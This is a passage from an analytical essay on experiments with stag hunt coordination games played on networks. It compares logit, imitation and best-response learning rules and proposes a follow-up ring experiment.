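Nearly half of the participants chose stag when two of their neighbours hunted hare, even though stag earned 50 points and hare 70. When only one neighbour hunted hare, 91% chose stag, although it earned only 5 points more than hare. A logit rule that depends only on the payoff difference does not fit these choices, because it would predict an even split near the point of indifference, which lies between one and two hare-hunting neighbours.

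Following the majority of one's neighbours would produce much the same table. This rule doesn't favour the risk-dominant choice, so the first-round choices largely decide the outcome. But the participants moved closer to best response over time. When their neighbours were evenly split, 48% chose hare in the first ten rounds and 60% in the last ten. Longer sessions might therefore agree better with the theory, though people may also have chosen stag early to encourage others while many rounds remained.

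Past choices mattered here too. Among people with two hare-hunting neighbours, 76% of those who had just hunted hare did so again, while only 33% of those who had just hunted stag switched to hare. This may reflect habit or lasting differences between people. The distinction matters for theory because habit only slows the spread of a strategy, while a few people who always hunt hare can prevent hare hunting from disappearing or start it spreading again.

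The evidence on mistakes also counts against the usual models. The experiment in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games* examined how people react when someone deviates from an established equilibrium, and their reactions cast doubt on the claim that noise favours the risk-dominant outcome. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulated a repeated stag hunt between two agents who did not know the payoffs. They reached the efficient outcome when they learned slowly and tended to make mistakes. However, a pair that meets repeatedly is very different from a large population.

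Whether people copy successful neighbours depends partly on what they can see. Antonioni and colleagues told participants how many neighbours had chosen each strategy, but not what any neighbour earned, so nobody could copy the neighbour who earned the most. Berninghaus and colleagues gave similar information. Boun My and colleagues nevertheless found that a form of imitation fitted choices on their ring better than best response did, while best response fitted choices in the group where everyone played everyone.

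Research on other games also finds a mixture of rules. *Evolving Rules* (2025), a study of competing firms, notes that experiments often find both best response and imitation, in proportions that depend on the information people receive. According to *When groups attract* (2026), some participants learn from how successful other people are and some from how common a choice is, and people tend to use whichever rule has predicted rewards better for them. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that imitation alone leaves up to 38% of changes in strategy unexplained.

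When players follow different rules, the outcome need not be an average of what each rule predicts. *Evolving Rules* describes a model by Juang (2002) in which players are paired at random, and some choose best responses while others imitate. If the rules are fixed, the long-run outcome depends on the proportion of players using each one. If players can also change rules, everyone ends up at the efficient equilibrium.

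It would be fairly cheap to test the prediction that imitators on a long enough ring will reach the efficient outcome. If each player has four neighbours, the ring needs more than 16 players, and Cassar's had 18. The experimenter would also have to show participants what their neighbours earned, start some groups with mostly hare hunters, and hide those earnings in a second treatment.
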